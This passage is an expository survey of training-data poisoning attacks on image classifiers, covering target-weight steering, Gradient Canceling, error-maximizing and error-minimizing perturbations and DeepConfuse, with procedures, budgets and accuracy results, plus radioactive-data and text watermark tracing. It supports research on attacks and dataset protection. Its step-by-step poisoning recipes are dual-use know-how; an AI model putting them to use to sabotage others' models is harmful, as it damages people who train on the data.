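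The algorithm changes pixels, which gives it less control over the features. For a small enough step, the score under the target weights rises in proportion to the sum of the absolute values of its pixel gradients. So the features move partly toward the target, but also sideways, in directions that differ between images. Much of this sideways movement cancels over the dataset, as random shifts do, so perturbations computed one image at a time can still add up to a shift toward the target.

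### A proof for a different algorithm

Chan-Hon-Tong's appendix describes another algorithm, for two classes only, that comes with a partial proof. Let θ_fair be the weights that the SVM learns from clean data. For each training image with features z, he computes new features

$$z^* = z + \tau\big[(\theta_{\text{fair}}\cdot z)\,\theta_{\text{poison}} - (\theta_{\text{poison}}\cdot z)\,\theta_{\text{fair}}\big],$$

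and then searches for a small pixel perturbation that brings the image's features as close as possible to z*. When τ is small, this formula is almost exactly a rotation. It turns every feature vector by the same small angle, from θ_fair toward θ_poison, and leaves all directions outside the plane of those two vectors alone.

An SVM's objective depends only on the length of its weights and on their products with the data, and rotations preserve both. Rotating all the data therefore rotates the solution in the same way. If every search succeeds, the victim's weights become approximately

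$$\theta_{\text{hack}} \approx \theta_{\text{fair}} + \tau\big[\|\theta_{\text{fair}}\|^2\,\theta_{\text{poison}} - (\theta_{\text{poison}}\cdot\theta_{\text{fair}})\,\theta_{\text{fair}}\big].$$

Multiplying both sides by θ_poison shows how much closer they have come to the target:

$$\theta_{\text{hack}}\cdot\theta_{\text{poison}} - \theta_{\text{fair}}\cdot\theta_{\text{poison}} \approx \tau\big[\|\theta_{\text{fair}}\|^2\|\theta_{\text{poison}}\|^2 - (\theta_{\text{fair}}\cdot\theta_{\text{poison}})^2\big].$$

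The right-hand side is never negative, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. It equals τ times the squared lengths of the clean weights and the target times sin²ω, where ω is the angle between them. When the target is exactly opposite to the clean weights, ω is 180° and the gain is zero, because two opposite vectors don't define a plane to rotate in. At 170° the gain is only 3% of its value at 90°. The argument is therefore weakest for targets nearly opposite to the clean weights, which are the ones a poisoner would most want.

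Chan-Hon-Tong acknowledges that the poisoner must control every training sample and that τ is hard to choose, because a small τ gives little poisoning power and a large one may break the approximation. The proof also assumes that an invisible pixel change can produce the required features for every image. It shows only that the weights move toward the target and does not bound how far accuracy falls. He reports no experiments with this version.

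### Results with every image changed

In the main experiments, Chan-Hon-Tong applied the return favor algorithm to all the training images, retrained the SVM, and measured its accuracy on the clean test set.

| Dataset | Clean training data | One pass (±1 per value) | Three passes (up to ±3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 75% | 63% | 48% |
| CIFAR-100 | 53% | 40% | 22% |

The largest drop in accuracy was 31 percentage points, from changes of about 1% of the pixel range. Even after three passes, the SVM was well above random guessing on both datasets. Its weights had moved only part of the way toward the target weights, which would misclassify nearly everything. A single pass of poisoning lowered accuracy by 12 points on CIFAR-10 and 13 on CIFAR-100. An ordinary adversarial attack on the test images, with clean training data, lowered it by 18 and 15. When the target weights were reversed,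 the same poisoning procedure raised accuracy.

As a control, he used the clean model's own weights, θ_fair, in place of θ_poison. Accuracy did not change on CIFAR-10 and fell by 2 points on CIFAR-100. He concludes that the attack depends on target weights that carry information about the test set.

The control doesn't establish this, because his description fits two different experiments. If he put θ_fair into the algorithm, each image moved further toward its own class, and training should have produced weights much like θ_fair. That control replaces both bad weights with good ones and test data with training data, so it can't separate the effects of the two changes. But he also calls the images adversarial examples, which would have moved away from their own class. The control would then be very close to the attack, except that the direction came from training data instead of test data.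 Its failure would suggest that the attack mainly harms the particular test images used to make the target. A clearer control would have used the reverse of θ_fair as the target. The wrong-class perturbations of Tao and colleagues suggest that this can work on deep networks. They sharply reduced accuracy even though they were made with a network trained without test data, but their perturbation budget was larger.

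### The test set on both sides

Chan-Hon-Tong fitted the target to the test images and then scored the poisoned model on the same images. He defends this as the usual setting in data poisoning, where the attacker knows the test data but can't change them. That fits an attacker who wants to spoil a result on a known benchmark. But a saboteur who wants the model to fail in use, or a data owner who wants to make a dataset useless, needs the trained model to fail on new images.

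In the mixture with 40,000 weak features, suppose the poisoner averages 10,000 labelled test samples to get weights θ_test, and moves each training sample against its label by 5/9 of θ_test. With plenty of training data, the averaging learner then gets 50% of those test samples right, but 93% of new samples. This is because θ_test includes each test sample's own noise. When θ_test scores that sample, the noise lines up with its own copy in all 40,000 features, which adds 40,000/10,000 = 4 to a score that averages only 5 on new samples. The perturbation therefore works almost twice as strongly against the test samples as against new ones.

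An SVM on VGG features may overfit more than this, or much less. Chan-Hon-Tong did not score his models on a third set of images, so we can't tell from his figures how much of the loss would carry over to new images. A tester can avoid this problem by splitting the held-out images in two, fitting the target to one half and scoring the model on the other.

### Victims that train every layer

Yuan and Wu compared their own attack with a version of the return favor algorithm that removes the overlap with the test set. They trained a crafting network on the training images, then obtained the target weights by retraining its last layer with gradient ascent on separate validation images, to make the network perform as badly as possible. They perturbed all the remaining training images in ten steps, with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and trained every layer of the victim models from scratch. The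 table gives the victim models' test accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs.

| Victim model | Clean data | Perturbed with a fully connected crafting network | Perturbed with a convolutional crafting network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 5 layers | 49.57% | 37.79% | 41.31% |
| Small convolutional network | 78.12% | 74.71% | 73.80% |
| ResNet-18 | 91.92% | 88.76% | 89.54% |
| DenseNet-121 | 92.71% | 88.81% | 90.50% |

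The two modern networks, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, lost between 2 and 4 points of accuracy, although the budget was more than twice Chan-Hon-Tong's largest. Yuan and Wu's own attack lowered ResNet-18's accuracy to 33.29%. According to Hapuarachchi and Xiong, several later methods are even more effective.

More optimization by the poisoner would probably not have helped. When Yuan and Wu replaced the ten steps with a single step as large as the budget, the fully connected victim scored 37.83%, almost exactly the same as with ten steps. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, one large step did more harm than ten small ones, leaving a fully connected victim at 67.38% instead of 74.23%.

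Yuan and Wu blame a lack of cooperation between the perturbations, since each is computed from only its own image and the fixed target, without accounting for the others. Their own attack supports this explanation. It left ResNet-18 with 89.78% accuracy when they computed perturbations one image at a time, but 39.68% when they computed them jointly for groups of 4,000 images. The shared target does give return favor perturbations a common direction, which was evidently enough against a frozen network.

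Steering is also harder when the victim learns its own features, because the target weights refer to the crafting network's features, such as "multiply feature 17 by −0.3". Nothing makes a newly trained network put the same pattern in feature 17, or learn that pattern at all. Many settings of its weights can also fit the perturbed images equally well, and training may find one far from the target. Yuan and Wu changed the victim, the source of the target and the way of computing it together, so their results don't show how much each change contributed to the weaker effect.

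### Computing the exact pull on the weights

Before Chan-Hon-Tong, Mei and Zhu (2015) had already used training data to steer a model toward chosen weights. *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners* borrowed the idea from machine teaching, in which a teacher who already knows the right model designs a training set from which a student will learn it. Their attacker minimizes the squared distance between the learned weights and the target weights, plus a penalty for changing the data.

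Mei and Zhu's learners are simple enough to solve, so they do not need the "return the favor" assumption about training. At the optimum of a convex problem, the weights satisfy a known set of equations, the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions. Mei and Zhu differentiate those equations to calculate how the trained weights change with each value in the dataset, without unrolling the training run. They take one gradient step on the data, retrain, and repeat.

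In one experiment, Mei and Zhu attacked an SVM that sorted 1,600 wines into good and bad from 11 measurements. They wanted to make alcohol content look like the only measurement that mattered, so they got their target weights by relabelling the wines by alcohol content alone and training an SVM on those labels. They compared their method with a simpler attack, close to the return favor idea, that moves each wine to the nearest point where the target weights classify it with no loss. Both attacks reached the target. The simpler attack had an effort score of 515 and theirs had 370. The score is based on squared changes, so the simpler attack moved the wines about 18% further.

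Both attacks changed the data conspicuously. By Mei and Zhu's definition of effort, a score of 370 means that a typical wine moved by about 2.2 standardized units, when a typical wine lies only about 3.3 units from the average. Each wine has only 11 features, too few to spread the change thinly.

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, asked which target weights poisoning can produce at all. Their poisoner adds new samples to a clean dataset, and the samples need not resemble the originals. Training can stop at the target weights w only if the total gradient there is zero, so the poisoned samples have to cancel the gradient from the clean ones. Write $g_{\text{clean}}$ and $g_{\text{poison}}$ for the average gradients at w, and $\varepsilon_d$ for the number of poisoned samples per clean sample. The condition is

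$$g_{\text{clean}} + \varepsilon_d\,g_{\text{poison}} = 0.$$

For logistic regression, a linear classifier with a smooth loss, this leads to a minimum share of poisoned data. If the target weights give a sample's true label a score of t, the product of w with that sample's gradient is $-t/(1+e^t)$. Clean samples that the target gets badly wrong have large negative scores, and their contribution to this product is positive and has no upper limit. A poisoned sample can contribute at most 0.278 in the other direction. The poisoner therefore needs

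$$\varepsilon_d \ge \frac{w\cdot g_{\text{clean}}}{0.278}.$$

In a two-dimensional test, Lu and colleagues reduced accuracy from 100% to 0% once the share of poisoned samples passed this threshold, but failed to do so below it.

The formula shows that the return favor rule can weaken a poisoned sample's pull by raising its score too far. The pull is strongest, at 0.278, when the sample's score under the target weights is about 1.28. At a score of 5 it has dropped to 0.033, because the target weights already classify the sample confidently and its gradient is almost zero. Raising the score further makes the target weights fit the perturbed samples better, which is useful if the poisoner controls all the data. If clean samples remain, though, the poisoned samples counteract them less.

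Lu and colleagues turn the condition into an attack, Gradient Canceling, which adjusts the poisoned samples to minimize the total gradient at the target weights. They get their targets by directly editing a trained model's weights to lower its accuracy. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the edit lowered accuracy by 21.69 points, and reproducing the edited weights by poisoning would take an estimated minimum of 1.29 poisoned samples per clean one. But a poisoner can do much of the damage without reaching the target. Adding only 3% poisoned samples lowered accuracy by 13.73 points after retraining, compared with 5.54 for an earlier attack that uses no target.

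The changes in these samples were visible, and some samples may not have been valid images. On MNIST, when Lu and colleagues kept the poisoned values within the range of the clean data, the loss for logistic regression at 3% fell from 22.79 to 11.28 points. The attack also assumes that the poisoner knows the victim's architecture and clean training data. Lu and colleagues treat changing the whole training set as the limiting case of their theory. No clean gradient is left to cancel in that case, so the only remaining question is whether the allowed perturbations can bring the gradient at the target to zero.

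Target weights can also be used to measure risk. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) considers attacks that aim to make a model misclassify one particular test sample. It estimates how hard such an attack would be by searching for weights that get only that sample wrong, so that defenders can see which samples are most exposed.

### Steering toward a harmless mark

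A data owner may want to steer a model's weights, without making the model worse, so they can later prove that someone trained it on their data. *Radioactive data* (Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues, 2020) does this by choosing a secret random direction u for each class and moving the features of that class's images slightly along u, without changing the labels. As in the return favor algorithm, the classifier's weights for a class are built from sums of that class's feature vectors, so they pick up a small component along u.

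The method turns the feature shift into a pixel change by running a form of projected gradient descent through a fixed network, with an L∞ budget. The objective rewards movement along u and penalizes large changes in both pixels and features. The method rounds the pixels to whole numbers every ten steps, and averages over random crops and resizings so that the mark survives the usual alterations during training. The marked images have a signal-to-noise ratio of 42 decibels, which means a typical change of about 2 per pixel value on the 0-to-255 scale.

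The owner then tests whether the trained weights align with u more closely than expected by chance. The test uses the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for parallel vectors and 0 for perpendicular ones. If the model was not trained on marked data, the cosine averages zero with a standard deviation of 1/√d, where d is the number of features. For the 512 features of a ResNet-18, the standard deviation is about 0.044 for one class. Averaging over the 1,000 classes of ImageNet would reduce it to about 0.0014, so even a tiny alignment would be detectable.

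The features of a model trained from scratch don't align with those of the crafting network, so Sablayrolles and colleagues pass clean held-out images through both networks and fit a linear map from one set of features to the other. They can then compare the new model's weights with the original directions. If the owner can see only the model's output scores, a lower loss on marked images than on unmarked ones is evidence that the model trained on the marked images.

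Marking only 1% of the ImageNet training images made the mark detectable in a ResNet-18 with a false-alarm probability below one in 10,000, and changed the model's accuracy by no more than 0.1 percentage points. Even when half of the data was marked, the weights for each class still had a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with the direction that naturally identified that class. The mark does little harm because a random direction in a space of hundreds of features is nearly perpendicular to the directions that separate the classes. Marking also requires moving the weights far less than an attack does, because the data's owner only has to shift them more than chance would, while a poisoner has to overcome everything the model learns from the clean features.

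The tracing idea has since spread to text, though without adversarial perturbations. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) describes experiments in which the language model Llama-2-chat-7B wrote instructions and answers with a hidden statistical preference for certain words. Another model, fine-tuned on data that included this text, showed detectable traces of the preference.

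## Using adversarial examples as training data

The return favor algorithm needs a set of bad target weights, and Chan-Hon-Tong built his from the test set. Fowl and colleagues need neither target weights nor the test set. They train a network, the crafting model, on clean data, run an ordinary adversarial attack against it on every training image, and release the attacked images with their true labels. The perturbations are error-maximizing, meaning each one raises the crafting model's loss on the image's true label.

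### One optimization in place of two

The poisoner's original problem contains the victim's whole training run. Fowl and colleagues replace it with

$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\sum_i L\big(f(x_i+\delta_i;\theta^*),\,y_i\big),$$

where θ* stands for the crafting model's weights, which stay fixed. The victim doesn't appear in this formula. Each term of the sum depends on a single image, so the poisoner can perturb the images one at a time, in any order. A company that receives its users' pictures day by day could perturb each one as it arrives. The method of Huang and colleagues, by contrast, needs the whole dataset at once.

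The procedure for CIFAR-10 is short.

1. Train a ResNet-18 on the clean images for 40 epochs (passes over the data). This is the crafting model.
2. Run 250 steps of PGD on each training image, raising the loss on its true label and keeping every pixel value within the budget. Random image alterations of the kind used in training are part of the gradient calculation, so that the perturbation is more likely to survive them.
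3. Keep the true labels and release the images.

The victim then trains a new network, unknown to the poisoner, from random starting weights. For ImageNet, Fowl and colleagues downloaded a trained ResNet-18 instead of training their own network in the first step.

Running 250 steps on every image takes about as much computation as 250 epochs of training. A typical CIFAR-10 run, including training the crafting model, took about six hours on four graphics cards. Starting from an already trained model and running PGD only once per image would cut this time by a factor of about eight.

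For a linear classifier with two classes, error-maximizing perturbations are return favor perturbations whose target is the clean weights with their signs reversed, because raising the loss under the clean weights moves the pixels in the same direction as lowering the loss under the reversed weights. Chan-Hon-Tong's experiments did not include this reversed target as a control. With ten classes and a deep network, the two methods are no longer identical.

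### Any wrong class, or a chosen one

The objective above is untargeted. It rewards any increase in the loss, so PGD pushes each image toward whichever wrong class is easiest to reach. Fowl and colleagues also tried a class-targeted version, which pushes every image of a class toward the same wrong class:

$$\min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\sum_i L\big(f(x_i+\delta_i;\theta^*),\,g(y_i)\big).$$

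Here g is a permutation that maps every class to a different one. It shifts each class three places along in the numbering, so on CIFAR-10 aeroplane images were perturbed toward the cat class and cat images toward the frog class. The released images keep their true labels, y.

The table gives accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images for five kinds of victim, all trained on images perturbed with a ResNet-18.

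| Victim model | Clean data | Untargeted, 4/255 | Class-targeted, 4/255 | Untargeted, 8/255 | Class-targeted, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 94.56% | 40.14% | 23.79% | 6.25% | 7.25% |
| VGG-19 | 92.24% | 52.97% | 28.49% | 10.98% | 7.03% |
| GoogLeNet | 94.68% | 41.06% | 23.05% | 7.03% | 7.08% |
| DenseNet-121 | 94.90% | 42.91% | 20.90% | 7.16% | 6.22% |
| MobileNetV2 | 92.31% | 33.99% | 20.53% | 6.11% | 7.15% |

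A ResNet-18 trained on data with random noise, at a budget of 8/255, reached 90.52% accuracy. The best earlier method in the comparison, from Huang and colleagues, lowered its accuracy to 19.85%. Most of the accuracies at 8/255 are below the 10% expected from guessing, so the victim models had learned something that made their answers systematically wrong.

At 8/255, the untargeted and class-targeted objectives do about equally well on CIFAR-10. At 4/255, the class-targeted objective does clearly more damage to every victim model. The gap is much larger on ImageNet, where a ResNet-18 trained on clean data reached 66.56% accuracy. Untargeted perturbations lowered that to 45.07% at 4/255 and 36.63% at 8/255, while class-targeted ones lowered it to 3.57% and 1.45%.

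Fowl and colleagues suspect that the number of classes explains this. With 1,000 classes, untargeted perturbations can push images into relatively few of them. If images from hundreds of classes all take on traces of the same wrong class, those traces don't help predict any particular label, so training doesn't push the victim to learn them. A permutation avoids this because it pairs each wrong class with exactly one true label. The untargeted results also varied with the attack's random starting point, and the published figures come from one of the better runs. The class-targeted version is therefore the better choice for a poisoner with many classes or a tight budget.

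These tests all perturbed every training image. The damage largely disappears once the victim also has a fair amount of clean data, although Fowl and colleagues got strong results on a face dataset in which they perturbed only the images of the people to be protected.

### How many steps, and against which model

Adversarial examples made with a weaker attack are less effective as poison. With 50 PGD steps instead of 250, a ResNet-18 victim kept 16.53% accuracy, and with 100 it kept 9.87%. The fast gradient sign method, which takes a single large step, left it at 76.35%. By contrast, Yuan and Wu had found almost no difference between one step and ten for the return favor algorithm. Liu and colleagues credit the higher step count with making the method work at all, since Huang and colleagues had earlier found that training on 20-step adversarial examples did not stop networks from learning.

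The choice of crafting model matters less, as long as the model was trained normally. Fowl and colleagues crafted perturbations with five architectures and tested each set on the same five victims. ResNet-18 gave the strongest perturbations and VGG-19 the weakest, but even VGG-19's kept every victim's accuracy below 24%. Using the same architecture for crafting and victim brought no advantage. A VGG-19 victim reached 20.88% accuracy when trained on images perturbed with a VGG-19, and 10.98% when trained on images perturbed with a ResNet-18. A bigger crafting model isn't necessarily better either, since ResNet-50 produced weaker perturbations than the smaller ResNet-18 for every victim.

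The method fails, however, when the crafting model is adversarially trained. Victim models still reached between 77.70% and 85.58% accuracy when the perturbations were computed on an adversarially trained ResNet-18. This fits Fowl and colleagues' explanation of why the attack works, which they took from earlier work on why adversarial examples exist.

### Networks that learn from wrong labels

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that adversarial perturbations alter real evidence about an image's class, of a kind that people can't see. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average,

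$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\,f(x)\,\big]\ge\rho>0,$$

and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst perturbation within the budget,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0.$$

A non-robust feature passes the first test but fails the second, as the weak features in the earlier mixture do at a budget of 0.02. Ordinary training favors useful features whether or not they are robust.

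To find out whether real networks rely on such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks entirely mislabelled. For each CIFAR-10 image, they picked a wrong class and ran 100 steps of PGD against a trained ResNet-50, changing the image by at most 0.5 in L2 norm, so that the network would classify it as that class. They then labelled the image with the wrong class, so a person might see a photograph of a bird labelled "cat".

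They chose the wrong classes in two ways. In one, they picked a class at random for each image, so the visible content no longer predicted the label. In the other, they always used the next class in the list, so every image labelled "cat" showed a bird. A network that learned from the visible content of this second set would classify clean images of birds as cats and get almost everything wrong.

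| Training data | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, nine broad classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed toward a random class, labelled with it | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed toward the next class, labelled with it | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The figures are accuracies on clean test images with their true labels. Networks that had never seen a correctly labelled image classified many of them correctly, so the perturbations must have contained something that also distinguishes natural cats from natural birds. (The budget for the larger ImageNet photographs was an L2 norm of 3.)

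The random-class result is the weaker evidence. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, points out that a push toward "cat" may also add a faint trace of the features that people see. A network can learn from even a faint trace when the rest of the picture carries no information about the label. Goh trained a linear classifier that could use only ten provably robust features. It reached 23.5% accuracy on clean images after training on the random-class data, but only 6.81% after training on the next-class data. The next-class result of Ilyas and colleagues therefore can't come from this leakage, at least as far as a linear test can detect.

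### The same experiment with the labels put right

Moving every label in the next-class dataset back by one turns this experiment into a poisoning attack, as Nakkiran (2019) pointed out in an addendum to *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. All the labels are then correct. Because the names of the classes are arbitrary, a network trained on this version learns exactly what it would have learned before, except that its answers also move back by one. It therefore calls 43.7% of clean images by the name of the previous class, with cats labeled as birds and dogs as deer, so its clean accuracy can't exceed 56.3%. Nakkiran got this result from a symmetry argument, without a new training run, two years before Fowl and colleagues published theirs.

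The same reversal occurs in the mixture. The error-maximizing perturbation is the earlier shift against the label, except that it also moves the strong feature by 0.02. An averaging learner trained on this data classifies 98.7% of the perturbed samples correctly, but only 8.8% of the clean ones. Swapping the two labels before training reverses the sign of the learned weights and raises the clean accuracy to 91.2%.

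The models that Fowl and colleagues poisoned behave much like this. A ResNet-18 classified 99.99% of the perturbed training images correctly, but only 6.16% of the same images without their perturbations. The first figure rules out the explanation that poisoned images prevent the network from training. The second shows that clean versions of the network's own training images are adversarial examples to it, so its failures aren't limited to new images.

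The pattern of mistakes is more informative. For the class-targeted attack, Fowl and colleagues compared the crafting model's predictions on the perturbed images with the victim's predictions on clean test images. The two networks confused the same pairs of classes. If dogs had been pushed toward cats, the victim had been trained on cat features labeled "dog", and it classified clean cats as dogs. There would be no reason to expect this particular mistake if the perturbations had only damaged the images or added an arbitrary pattern to each class.

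### Relabelling, and what else it might explain

Fowl and colleagues also repeated the relabelling test on their own images, replacing each true label with the crafting model's output on the perturbed image. The ResNet-18 victim's accuracy on clean images rose from 6.25% to 75.69% when the new labels were the crafting model's full list of class probabilities, and to 78.98% when they were only its most probable class.

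A further test removed all the cat photographs from a relabelled class-targeted dataset. The only images still labelled "cat" were perturbed aeroplanes, yet the trained network could recognize clean cats. It also tended to classify clean frogs as trucks. The frog photographs had been pushed toward trucks and relabelled "truck", and removing the cats had left no images labelled "frog". The network had therefore learned from the visible frogs as well as from the perturbations on them, which shows that non-robust features compete with the visible content of a picture rather than simply replacing it.

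The relabelling results may have another explanation. The wrong labels come from a trained network, so they could pass on what that network learned, whatever the perturbations contain. Researchers call this kind of copying distillation. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, demonstrated it with unperturbed images. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two epochs, collected the 18,768 training images that it got wrong, and labelled them with its wrong answers. A new network trained on those images alone reached 49.7% accuracy on the clean test set. He also used a classifier of handwritten digits to label photographs of clothing, and a network trained on those labelled photographs recognized 91.04% of the digits.

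Fowl and colleagues tested whether the crafting model's labels carry information on their own, using SVHN, a dataset of house numbers photographed from the street. They labelled those images with the CIFAR-10 crafting model's answers and trained new networks on them. The networks scored between about 30% and 41% on CIFAR-10, which Fowl and colleagues treat as a failure. That is far below 79%, but it is three or four times what guessing would give, so the labels evidently do carry some information. The test may also understate how much, since labels on unperturbed photographs of animals and vehicles might carry more, as they did in Wallace's experiment. In an untargeted attack, the wrong class is also often likely to be one that the picture already slightly resembles, so the new label may partly reflect the original picture. The rise to 75.69% therefore shows that networks can learn a lot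 from the perturbed images and their new labels together, but not how much of that comes from the perturbations.

Nakkiran's main experiment separates the two readings better. He made adversarial examples that fool one network and no other. At each step he lowered the target network f's loss on the wrong class t, while also lowering the loss on the true class y for an ensemble of ten other networks $f_i$:

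$$L(f,x,t)+\mathbb{E}_i\big[L(f_i,x,y)\big].$$

At 8/255, these examples fooled the target network 98.6% of the time, about as often as ordinary PGD examples did (99.6%). But they fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for PGD examples. He then repeated the next-class experiment with both kinds.

| Perturbations, 8/255 | Clean images given their true class | Clean images given the next class |
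|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD, 10 steps | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Made not to transfer | 2.5% | 75.9% |

Both datasets pair each image with the label the target network predicts for it. If those labels were enough to pass on the target network's knowledge, a new network trained on either dataset should have learned something about the true classes. This happened only with the dataset whose perturbations transfer to other networks. As Ilyas and colleagues said in their reply to Wallace, distillation can't explain the difference unless it means passing on features, which they had already proposed.

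By the same symmetry as before, the last column also measures poisoning. It is the clean accuracy a victim would have after training on these images with their true labels. Ordinary class-targeted PGD would leave it at 40.4%, and perturbations that don't transfer would leave it at 75.9%, although both fool the crafting model almost every time. So a poisoning attack's strength can't be judged by how often the perturbed images fool the crafting model. The fooling rate is near its maximum after ten steps, while the results of Fowl and colleagues suggest that the damage to the victim keeps growing for hundreds more.

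Nakkiran's result also limits the explanation to some adversarial examples. Others exploit quirks of a single network and contain nothing useful to other networks. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and confirms that networks trained on the remaining adversarial examples, with labels that look wrong, still do well on natural images. Nakkiran also objects that the formal definition of a non-robust feature is vacuous, because every dataset has features that satisfy it. The case for the explanation therefore depends more on the experiments than on the definition.

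Those experiments don't show how large the effect is. Even the perturbations that don't transfer would reduce a victim's accuracy, since 75.9% is well below the 90.52% measured with random noise in Fowl and colleagues' test, though the two studies trained their networks differently. Features of the wrong class explain why victims score below chance and which classes they confuse, but may not explain the whole loss of accuracy. A network might also use the perturbation as an easy pattern that has little to do with any natural class.

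### How the method ranks now

Fowl and colleagues' method was the strongest of those they compared in 2021. It did worse in two comparisons from 2026, both of which used CIFAR-10 with every training image perturbed.

| Comparison | Victim model | Clean accuracy after poisoning | Rank by lowest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fowl and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 6.25% | 1st of 5 |
| Liu and colleagues, with random flips and crops | ResNet-18 | 19.11% | 4th of 9 |
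| Liu and colleagues, without them | ResNet-18 | 35.90% | 8th of 9 |
| Hapuarachchi and Xiong | ResNet-50, already trained on other data | 76.56% | 8th of 8 |

Liu and colleagues used the published code for the class-targeted version, which had reduced the same architecture's accuracy to 7.25% in the original tests. Details of the victim model's training may explain the gap. In their test with flips and crops, Self-Ensemble Protection did best, reducing accuracy to 8.94%. It builds on the same idea but attacks several snapshots of the crafting model saved during its training. Liu and colleagues' own method came second with 12.87%. It computes its perturbations on a linear classifier in about 40 seconds, while Fowl and colleagues' method took them about 11 hours.

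The last row of the table is harder to interpret because Hapuarachchi and Xiong started from a pretrained network, and they warn that rankings of these methods depend heavily on the dataset and the architecture. They also found that earlier studies disagree on whether error-maximizing perturbations do more damage than Yuan and Wu's attack. Part of the disagreement may come from different step counts, so a report that the method failed or succeeded means little without the number of steps. One study they cite generated error-maximizing perturbations in about half an hour, a small fraction of the time Liu and colleagues needed, though different hardware could also explain the gap.

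The ranking also depends on the purpose. Fowl and colleagues tried to make accuracy as low as possible, which is what a saboteur wants. Liu and colleagues prefer accuracy close to random guessing, because a model scoring below chance has still learned useful features and attached them to the wrong classes. This is a practical weakness of class-targeted crafting for a data owner, since a single permutation of the classes corrects the model's labels. A victim with a few clean, labelled images of each class could work out the permutation from the model's mistakes, rename the outputs, and probably recover much of the lost accuracy without retraining. Fowl and colleagues argue that a victim can't fix the labels without the crafting model, but that applies only to the untargeted version, where the wrong class varies from image to image.

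## Other ways to compute the changes, and what the model learns from them

Fowl and colleagues' method requires a network already trained on clean data and hundreds of gradient steps for every image. Other methods avoid one or both of these requirements. Two of them train a network on the perturbed images while computing the perturbations, and a third replaces the network with a formula. The methods that need the least compute use a linear classifier or no model.

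### A generator trained against a victim

Feng and colleagues keep the poisoner's nested problem but shorten the inner training run to a single step. Their method, DeepConfuse, trains a second network in rounds. This network, the generator, takes an image and returns a perturbation. Its last layer computes ε·tanh, which always lies between −ε and ε, so the perturbation stays within the L∞ limit.

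1. Give the victim new random weights and train it on images with the generator's current perturbations, saving its weights before every step.
2. Go back to each saved set of weights θ and compute the weights θ′ that one training step on the perturbed images would produce.
3. Measure the loss of θ′ on the same images without perturbations, and change the generator's weights ξ to raise that loss.
4. Start the next round with a new victim. Feng and colleagues ran 500 rounds.

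In symbols, with g for the generator and β for its learning rate, steps 2 and 3 are

$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha\nabla_\theta L\big(f_\theta(x+g_\xi(x)),y\big), \qquad \xi \leftarrow \xi + \beta\,\nabla_\xi L\big(f_{\theta'}(x),y\big).$$

The separate rounds matter because neither network converged when Feng and colleagues simply alternated between updating one and updating the other.

On CIFAR-10, with a budget of about 8/255, the method lowered the accuracy of a five-layer convolutional network from 77.28% to 28.77%. On a two-class ImageNet task, accuracy fell from 88.5% to 54.2%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 99.32% to 0.25%, but the budget was 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is far too large to hide. The MNIST perturbations also worked on a random forest and an SVM, which are not neural networks.

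The poisoner needs the training data and enough computing time to train hundreds of victim models. Once trained, the generator can perturb a new image in one forward pass, without using the image's label.

### Lowering the loss instead of raising it

Huang and colleagues compute error-minimizing perturbations, which make each image's loss on its true label as small as possible. They reason that a network learns from its errors, so an image that causes almost no error teaches it almost nothing. Their objective is

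$$\min_\theta \sum_i \min_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon} L\big(f(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),y_i\big).$$

Both minimizations lower the same loss, and clean data don't appear in the objective at all. The procedure alternates between them.

1. Start a crafting network from random weights and train it for a small number of steps on the images with their current perturbations.
2. Go through the whole training set and update every perturbation with a few steps of PGD, using the minus sign so that the loss falls.
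3. Repeat until the network's error rate on the perturbed images drops below a chosen threshold.

Huang and colleagues train the network only briefly in the first step, because a network trained for longer would learn to classify the pictures themselves, leaving little loss for the perturbations to remove.

Each image can have its own perturbation, or all images in a class can share one. The table shows a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean test images.

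| Dataset | Clean training data | Separate perturbation for each image | One perturbation per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | about 96% | 8.22% | 9.05% |
| CIFAR-10 | about 95% | 19.93% | 16.42% |
| CIFAR-100 | about 71% | 14.81% | 3.95% |

Perturbations shared by every image in a class do more damage on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than perturbations computed for each image, and Huang and colleagues needed only 20% of the training data to compute them. But they are easier to remove, because anyone who has the clean and perturbed versions of one image can subtract one from the other to find the perturbation, then remove it from the whole class.

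Even random noise works if every image of a class gets the same noise, but a victim can avoid its effect by stopping training early. In Huang and colleagues' tests, networks learned useful features for about 15 epochs before they started learning the noise instead. Error-minimizing perturbations kept accuracy low throughout training.

### Replacing the victim with a kernel

Yuan and Wu avoid training a victim by using a formula for what a very wide network would learn. As Yuan and Wu explain, the output of such a network stays close to its first-order expansion around the random starting weights θ₀:

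$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

Suppose the network takes one training step on image $x_j$ with a squared loss. Its weights move by $-\alpha\,(f(x_j)-y_j)\,\nabla_\theta f(x_j)$. Putting this into the expansion shows how much the output for some other image x changes:

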